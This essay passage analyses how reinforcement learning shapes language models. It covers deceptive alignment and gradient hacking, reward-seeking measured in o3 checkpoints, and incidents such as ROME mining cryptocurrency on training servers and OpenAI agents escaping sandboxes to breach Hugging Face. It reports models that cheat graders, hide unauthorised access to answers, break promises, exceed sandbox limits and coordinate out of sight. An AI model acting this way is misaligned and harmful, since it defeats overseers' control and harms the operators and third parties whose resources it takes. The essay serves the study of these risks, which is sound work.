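Training on passive data could also produce a network that is an agent internally. Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that has a goal unrelated to prediction and predicts well only because this keeps training from changing it. They think prediction is less likely than other objectives to produce such a network. Once a network has a good model of the world, the goal "predict the next word" takes very little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. An unrelated goal would therefore be little or no simpler than prediction. Next-word training also gives no direct reward for anything that happens later, and representing the fact that it is in training helps a network only slightly.

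Even so, a network that predicts people well needs some machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. Training by gradient descent might lead the network to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues think this is especially likely if the network is then trained with reinforcement learning.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that hidden goals make a theory longer. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is seen, and elaborate scheming would take many more than ten. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. The arithmetic is right for theories of the world, but gradient descent produces networks and may not favor brevity in the same way. If a network can already plan, the extra machinery needed to direct that planning toward a new goal could be small.

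The 2026 argument is better because it requires only that dangerous patterns of answers be rare and that training not favour them, not that the network be free of internal agents. Reused planning machinery could undermine both conditions. A single mechanism might produce all 20 wrong verdicts, so their probabilities would not multiply. Training might also easily produce that mechanism, because most of it would already be in the network.

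As a further defence, Bengio and colleagues would make the system write out the statements that support its answer and give each a probability. A hidden plan would then have to appear in the explanation or make the probabilities inconsistent, which would raise the loss. They acknowledge that a network might have knowledge it could not put into words, which this defence would miss.

They also suggest an experiment that would not require building the whole system, in which researchers would train an existing language model further with the proposed objective and sorted data, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. An improvement would be evidence for the objective and the sorting, but weaker evidence about whether a predictor trained from scratch would be free of goals, because the existing model would have begun by imitating people.

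## A language model in the middle of reinforcement learning

Bengio and colleagues would forbid developers from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. Reinforcement learning trains a language model almost entirely through such rewards. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores each checkpoint's attempts at a batch of tasks, so each checkpoint produces the text that the next one learns from.

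The idea that a checkpoint is an agent looking after its own future combines three separate claims. The first is that the checkpoint acts, for example by writing code that a computer runs. The second is that it has aims, so that it would act differently if that served them better. The third is that it acts to protect those aims from further training. People often have aims without protecting them, as when someone who wants a cigarette would be glad to lose the craving.

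### Why each checkpoint shapes the next

Suppose a model has two ways of dealing with a bug. It can hide the error message (A), which earns a reward of 0, or fix the cause (B), which earns 1. Let p be the probability of B. The model computes p with a softmax, the standard way to turn scores for actions into probabilities, which for two actions amounts to the toy network's formula. Reinforcement learning then pushes the score for B up by an average of

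p(1 − p) × (reward for B − reward for A)

times the step size. The 1 − p is the push that B gets when the model tries it, and the p is there because the model tries it only that often. Supervised training on the label B gives the same push of 1 − p, but gives it at every step, whatever the model would have done.

| Probability of B | Average push from reinforcement learning | Push from the fixed label B |
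|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The update from a label is twice as large as the average reinforcement learning update when B's probability is 50 per cent, and 100 times as large when it is 1 per cent. With a step size of 1, the toy network would need six steps on fixed labels to raise that probability from 1 per cent to above 50 per cent, compared with about 110 average steps of reinforcement learning. Real updates come from samples, so they vary around the average. If the model makes eight attempts at a task when B's probability is 1 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance that none of them is B, in which case every attempt earns the same reward and the weights don't change.

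Fixed labels therefore correct a model most strongly when it is unlikely to produce the desired output, while reinforcement learning hardly corrects it in that case. The passive Atari networks did badly because their data never included the consequences of their own mistakes. A model in reinforcement learning gets plenty of data about what it does, but almost none about what it avoids.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, works through cases with more than two actions. The push on each action is its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's current average. Say a checkpoint writes a tidy fix 30 per cent of the time and a messy fix 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Both fixes earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average is 0.4 and both fixes have an advantage of 0.6. The push is therefore 0.18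 for the tidy fix and 0.06 for the messy one. The tidy fix gets further ahead at every step and eventually dominates, although both fixes earn the same reward. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, the messy fix would have dominated. When Geodesic simulated the sampling as well, runs that began with two equally good and equally likely actions could end up far apart, depending on what the model happened to try in the first few steps.

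For a while, training can reinforce a common behaviour more strongly than a rarer one that earns a higher reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80 per cent of the time and cheating always gets full marks. Suppose a checkpoint works honestly 28 per cent of the time, cheats 2 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. Training then pushes it towards honest work about ten times as strongly as towards cheating. Once those failures have gone, though, only cheating earns more than the average, and in this model enough training always ends in cheating.

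None of this requires a checkpoint to have desires. The difference between labels and rewards would appear even in a network with a single weight. Like the retrained newspaper, a checkpoint can greatly influence later data without steering them.

### Internal optimisers and gradient hacking

The worry that Scientist AI might hide an agent inside it goes back to 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned that training might produce a network that optimises for a goal of its own. Such a network is called deceptively aligned if it behaves well only to keep training from changing that goal. It may behave very differently after deployment.

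In gradient hacking, a more ambitious version of the same idea, part of the network manipulates the gradients so that training strengthens that part's goal rather than minimising the loss. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that this is probably impossible to sustain for long on fixed data, at least under an idealised form of gradient descent.

Suppose one part of the network, H, makes another part give wrong predictions. Gradient descent computes how much each weight contributes to the loss and changes all the weights at once. As long as H affects the output in the ordinary way, this changes H's inner workings, the signals going into it, the connections coming out of it, and how strongly everything downstream responds.

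A future benefit doesn't protect H either. Suppose H raises the loss now but would lower it by more next week. Each update depends only on the current examples, so next week's reduction doesn't affect it. For a similar reason, H isn't protected by being wired so that changing one weight would wreck the network's predictions. The gradient still measures only the effect of an infinitely small change to that weight. Training makes the change, the predictions get worse, and later steps repair the damage. Conjecture contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which accept any change that helps overall, so a harmful part can survive alongside a useful one.

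Real training has weaknesses that the ideal version doesn't. For example, developers cap very large gradients, and progress can be slow where the loss barely changes with the weights. Conjecture thinks developers could notice most attempts to exploit these weaknesses. The exception is a part of the model that raises the loss on some examples in a batch and lowers it on others, so that the changes cancel out in the average. The essay's author tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed, but says this could reflect a lack of creativity.

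The argument is convincing when part of a network makes it worse at its task. It is much less reassuring about deceptive alignment, because a network that predicts well in order to keep its goal has a low loss. Training therefore puts little pressure on such a network to change, so the network doesn't need to resist.

### When the model supplies the data

Conjecture restricts the argument to fixed data, and ends by noting that reinforcement learning gives a gradient hacker another way to influence training. If a model's outputs affect its later training data, a gradient hacker could strengthen itself through the outputs it produces.

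Much of the argument still applies to each update. Once a batch of attempts exists, the gradient reaches every weight that contributed to them, and sheltering, bargaining and threatening work no better than before. But the argument doesn't cover how the batch was produced. A network that avoids an action keeps it out of the data, and so escapes the correction that a fixed label would give. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours and motives the reward evaluates.

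Reinforcement learning won't necessarily produce networks that exploit this. A policy gradient credits an action for the reward from the same attempt, not for making the next checkpoint resemble the current one. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues' simple policy-gradient learner ignored its future selves until they added selection among many learners. So a checkpoint would probably need to have an aim and understand a good deal about its training before it could use its outputs in this way.

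To resist training this way, a model would also have to be very consistent. If the toy network emits "barks" only once in 1,000 attempts, that one attempt still gets almost the full push, which multiplies the odds of another by 2.7. Developers can also mix in fixed labels, which push hardest where reinforcement learning is weakest. *Exploration Hacking* found in 2026 that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning could resist some of it, though the most capable current models do not try to do this on their own.

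### Why traits spread

A checkpoint can also pass on habits that the reward neither asks for nor forbids. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that the mathematics is the same as for breeding animals. They define a trait as any property that one can score in a model's outputs or internal activity. The average level of the trait, T, changes after an update by

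ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

where s is an output's trait score, ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability, and Δs is any change in the score itself. E is the average over the old checkpoint's outputs, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists know this as the Price equation. For traits visible in the text, Δs is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

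Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. It apologises in 60 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so 40 per cent of all its answers contain an apology. An update makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers containing an apology rises to 44 per cent. This increase of 0.04 equals the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether it contains an apology. The grader scored only correctness, but apologies became more common because correct answers contained them more often.

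Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. To measure sycophancy, the researchers paired each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether the model's answer followed the suggestion.

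Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. This is a sensible way to earn reward, since guessing among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time. The Price equation closely matched the growth in sycophancy throughout training.

The match is unsurprising because the equation follows from the definitions. Calculating ω requires the probabilities from both the old and new checkpoints, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. The researchers could also produce sycophancy by changing the accuracy of the suggestions while keeping the reward rule the same, which is a more informative result.

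Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, also examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces a framework for measuring those pressures, and the researchers tested the framework on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning.

Variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an informal essay, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer spreads 10,000 attempts over ten kinds of task, the model practises each kind 1,000 times and can learn tricks specific to it. If the developer spreads them over 1,000 kinds, the model practises each only ten times, but in all 10,000 attempts it still practises working out what the grader checks.

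The essay explores this with a toy model that divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that just do the task. Reasoning about reward can win if it works better from the start or improves faster. If it also carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does, it can come to dominate however rare it was at first, provided that training is varied enough. The model assumes that practice at the task doesn't help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward, an assumption the essay calls probably unrealistic. One of the essay's readers points out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training should favour useful general skills as well as worrying ones.

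### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader to tell the two apart. It defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

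The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by generating thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world and fine-tuning two copies of the model on them. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the examiners wanted. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents give users the opposite preference because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

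Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

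They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model, from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

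Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

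Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure such gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

These results are good evidence that something like an aim became stronger during the run. The experiment resembles the causal test, since the researchers changed what the model believed its actions would earn, and the late checkpoint changed its actions accordingly. Højmark and colleagues also examined other explanations for the increase, such as later checkpoints having absorbed the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so having more chances to remember them. They found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for it.

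The aim is less clear. The late checkpoint may be pursuing reward, or it may be treating the grader as the best authority on what the task requires, as a builder might follow the safety inspector's wishes over the client's. Either would produce the figures in the table. The results also come from a single training run and cover only coding and a few situations that test honesty. A model could seek reward on coding tasks and behave differently in conversation.

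Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from tasks that are hard to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation must have influenced which actions it chose.

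### Cheating and wider misalignment

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour emerged as a model learned to reward hack. According to Højmark and colleagues, this and other research found more misaligned behaviour even on prompts unlike those used in training. They suggest that the models had come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

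Their measurements partly fit this explanation. They compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to only 15. The same kind of training can therefore affect different models very differently.

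Soubki and colleagues propose that this wider misalignment spreads the way apologies did in the example above. If the outputs that cheat successfully also tend to show contempt for the user's wishes, rewarding the cheating will make the contempt more common. Their experiments tested sycophancy and some internal features on arithmetic problems, so their explanation of misalignment is still a reasonable guess.

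One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers include instructions during training that permit or request the cheating, so that a model that cheats is doing what it was told. This narrows the gap between what developers reward and what they ask for, though Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still have unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere. If the same cheating does less damage when the instructions allow it, then what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded action meant in context.

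### Does a checkpoint protect its aims?

A checkpoint could seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because a high score would keep training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so their figures can't show which motive o3 had. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

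Some models have concealed what they did. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly reasoning about how someone might judge its work. But it could have hidden the theft just to pass this one task, without considering what later training would do to its goals.

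One reader of *Physics of RL* argues that a model can protect its goals from reinforcement learning only if it reasons about how its rewards will change it. A model that only wants to be released could more simply look as well behaved as possible whenever it suspects it is being evaluated. Both models would be deceptive, but only the first would be trying to control what its successors learn.

An aim may also survive training without any protection. Geodesic simulated a model with a mixture of good and bad motives that led to the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. Three runs began with different mixtures. Their success rates in training were indistinguishable because the reward depended only on the actions, but only the run in which good motives were more common at the start behaved well elsewhere. Training didn't remove the bad motives in the other runs, even though nothing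 protected them, because they earned as much reward as the good ones.

This is a toy model, and Geodesic stresses that it doesn't prove that language models behave this way. Geodesic also suggests a reason for optimism. A scheming motive has some chance of making a language model defect during training, so it predicts good behaviour slightly less well than an honest motive does. Over a long run, that small difference could shift the language model towards honesty even if scheming had a large head start.

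We would have clearer evidence that a model protects its preferences if a checkpoint knowingly gave up reward to keep a preference that training would otherwise have removed. The late version of o3 instead kept or broke promises depending on which it believed the grader rewarded, so it was hardly defending a view about promises.

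## The ROME training incident

A checkpoint can do damage without protecting its aims, or even having any. In December 2025, several Alibaba-affiliated teams reported that a language model had mined cryptocurrency on their training servers without being asked. News coverage identified the model as ROME, which writes and runs code. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), ROME has about 30 billion weights, with roughly 3 billion active at any time. The original account is a short passage in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about how the teams built ROME.

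### How ROME learned to act

ROME began as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the teams trained it further in three stages. In the first, it learned to predict about 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of fixed text, much of it about software. About 300 billion of these tokens came from records of stronger models, such as Claude and a larger Qwen model, working on tasks in simulated file systems and online shops. In the second, ROME learned to imitate about a million examples, which also came from other models.

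In the third stage, reinforcement learning, ROME generated its own actions. Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. ROME received a positive reward only if its work passed every test.

The teams kept the test files out of the sandbox until ROME had finished, so that it couldn't tailor its work to them. But the tests checked only the finished work, so if a checkpoint also used the computer for something else, its reward would change only if that made a test fail.

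### What the firewall caught

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to explore the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses heavy computation to earn new coins. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured firewall or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs.

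The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a type of connection to an outside computer that can let outsiders get past a firewall. The team also found that graphics chips intended for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow*, the model wasn't prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

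The account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check this explanation. It includes no logs, task prompts or model reasoning. It also omits the number of episodes, whether they became more common during training, whether they earned rewards, and who controlled the outside computer. The team analysed the logs statistically but published only the three categories of problem it derived from them, without counts.

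heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* states that the researchers ruled out prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads. The report's claim is narrower. It says that the task prompts didn't request the actions, which leaves open the possibility that a file in the sandbox did.

### Doubts about which model acted

The passage attracted little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. A forum discussion of it soon followed, titled *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*.

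One commenter there doubted that the model was ROME. The passage appears in the part of the report about preparing data, before the part about training. It begins with the collection of recorded attempts at tasks, and according to it, the team applied what it learned to later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other models, possibly including Claude, made many of those recordings. The passage refers only to "the agent", not to ROME by name. But it mentions reinforcement learning repeatedly, so it still seems more natural to read "the agent" as a version of ROME in training. If the commenter is right, though, the miner was a frozen model with tools, and the incident is not evidence about checkpoints.

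A later statement on X, from an account that appears to belong to Taotian Future Living Lab, made the incident less clear. The lab is one of the two groups that developed the training software, according to Alibaba's *ROLL* project page. According to the statement, a model was assigned to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The statement also said that monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected.

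This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the behaviour went beyond the sandbox, recurred over several runs and at first looked to the team like a break-in. The statement also doesn't explain the outside connection. It may describe only one of the episodes. The project page's updates, which run to June 2026, mention the report but no correction to it.

Another commenter noted that a detector made by Pangram Labs labelled the passage as AI-written and most of the rest of the report as human-written. This is little reason to doubt that the incident happened, because people often use language models to draft accounts of real events. It is a better reason not to read too much into the word "instrumental", since a language model may have chosen it.

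### Why a coding model might mine cryptocurrency

Safety researchers have long predicted that powerful AI systems would seek resources whatever their final goals, because money and computing power help with almost anything. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to this prediction. The Block went further and wrote that the model had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks.

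*Let It Flow* describes no such decision, and mining would have been an odd way to pursue the reward, because it uses up computing power and coins don't make a program pass its tests. Mining would help only if the model had a plan to spend the money, and nobody has published evidence of one. The outside connection makes more sense as a way to complete a task, for example if the task needed software that the sandbox blocked.

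Chance may have played a part, because reinforcement learning involves so many attempts that even very rare actions turn up. If a checkpoint starts mining in one attempt out of 50,000, it will do so about four times in 200,000 attempts, at irregular intervals. But mining takes several correct steps in a row, and a model choosing commands at random would almost never complete them, so something must have made those steps more likely.

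ROME's earlier training is an obvious candidate. The teams used about a million public software projects, along with developer forum discussions of tasks such as debugging and running servers. This material very probably includes mining programs and stories about hijacked machines. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* and *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a newspaper column, both suggest training data as a possible source. A model that reads about a mysteriously slow server might continue with the familiar story of someone finding a hidden miner, much as an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 continued the Jones Foods fiction. The statement on X describes something very similar.

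It's also possible that an intruder gained access through the model. A commenter on *sfv's shortform* suggests that the model may have installed a software package containing malicious code. The outside connection would have been almost useless to a model already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an intruder looking for machines to mine with. SC Media has reported earlier cases of hackers mining on Alibaba's cloud servers.

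The team's comparison of times doesn't rule out a malicious package, because its code would also start running just after the model used a tool. The alerts would also recur if several runs installed the same package. The best evidence against this explanation is the team's statement that the logs showed the model "proactively" taking the relevant steps. A competent team should be able to tell a model that writes a mining command from one that installs a bad package. How much weight the statement deserves depends on logs that outsiders haven't seen.

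On the published evidence, the model most likely mined because it was reproducing something familiar, and the huge number of attempts gave it the chance to do so. The outside connection is harder to explain this way, and malicious software explains it at least as well. A fairly small experiment could test whether reinforcement learning made these behaviors more common. The team could run the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning many times in the same sandboxes and count how often it mines or opens outside connections. If it does so as often as later checkpoints, reinforcement learning gave the model more opportunities to do these things but didn't make it more inclined to do them. If later checkpoints do so more often, rewards may have reinforced the behavior, as they did with apologies in the earlier example.

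### How far the evidence shows an agent

If the model was ROME in training, it had the closed action-perception loop that active inference requires, and it influenced its own later training data. The same would be true of any model trained this way, whether or not it mined cryptocurrency.

To apply the causal test, researchers would have to change what mining achieved and see whether the model's policy changed. For instance, they could tell the model that the chips had no connection to any cryptocurrency network. A model that was mining to get coins should stop, while one acting out a story about a hijacked server might carry on. Tests of goal-directedness would also need evidence from more than one situation. Researchers could check, for example, whether the model tried another route after the firewall blocked its first. The report mentions that the alerts recurred, but not that one attempt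 led to another. Evidence of internal planning would have to come from the model's reasoning or its activations.

Without any of this, the incident shows that a checkpoint could act beyond its limits, but not that it was an intermediate agent, which would also have to pursue ends. The experiments on o3 are better evidence of an aim because they came much closer to the causal test.

The mining influenced later training only through people's response to it. The team built practice tasks with similar traps, such as a code-editing job that could lead the model to alter protected system files. It then recorded safe ways of completing these tasks for use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the model had wanted its successors to go on mining, this training would have worked against that goal.

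### Harm before the final test

Mining cryptocurrency uses the same electricity whether a model has the goal of getting coins or is imitating a story about a hacker. Developers therefore need to worry about any checkpoint that can run code, whether or not it is an agent. Testing the finished model cannot prevent what earlier checkpoints did, and it may not reveal the problem. If a model mines in one attempt out of 50,000, a test with 1,000 attempts has only a 2 per cent chance of catching it.

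OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. In July, models that escaped during the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of several research models not intended for public release, on which OpenAI had begun reinforcement learning in May and June, drove the break-in. The models worked in sandboxes, some without internet access, but could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May. In early July they compromised it, causing an outage, and then exploited a separate flaw in it to escape.

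The break-in happened during testing, but training may have contributed to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence of this in one training run, where agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The account of ROME does not describe such an increase during training.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board to try to cheat on the test, and about 700 took part in the attack. An internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed a separate case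 in July, in which it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Safety checks need to begin when a checkpoint first gets tools. Checks that begin only when a company prepares to release a model would never have covered OpenAI's research model. A sandbox is also not enough by itself. *Let It Flow* describes sandbox software that restricts outgoing traffic, but the alarm came from the cloud provider's firewall. Developers need a second barrier that the model's environment doesn't control, and somebody with the authority to stop the run when an alert comes in. As the message board shows, noticing a warning sign achieves little if training and testing continue as before.

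### What fixed data would have changed

If the teams had trained ROME only on fixed data, no training step would have run its commands. The teams could also have searched the recordings for mining before ROME learned from them. The model would probably have been less capable, since the teams found that imitation alone was not enough for complicated tasks.

Other models would still have had to act in sandboxes to produce the recordings. If the commenter who doubted that the model was ROME is right, the mining happened while other models were producing these recordings, and training ROME only on fixed data would not have prevented it. The teams also tested the difficulty of possible reinforcement-learning tasks by running a version of ROME that had completed only its fixed-data stages, so a model trained on fixed data was already acting before reinforcement learning began.

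The risk in deployment would also remain. A frozen model that has learned about mining from text can try it as soon as somebody gives it a command line. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test, although its own reasoning indicated that it wouldn't. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere is a rival of Alibaba. It is unclear from Cohere's claim which stage of training was responsible, but a model could also learn to do this from fixed data. The advantage of fixed data is that developers can decide when the model first acts and make sure it does so in a test, on a machine disconnected from everything else.
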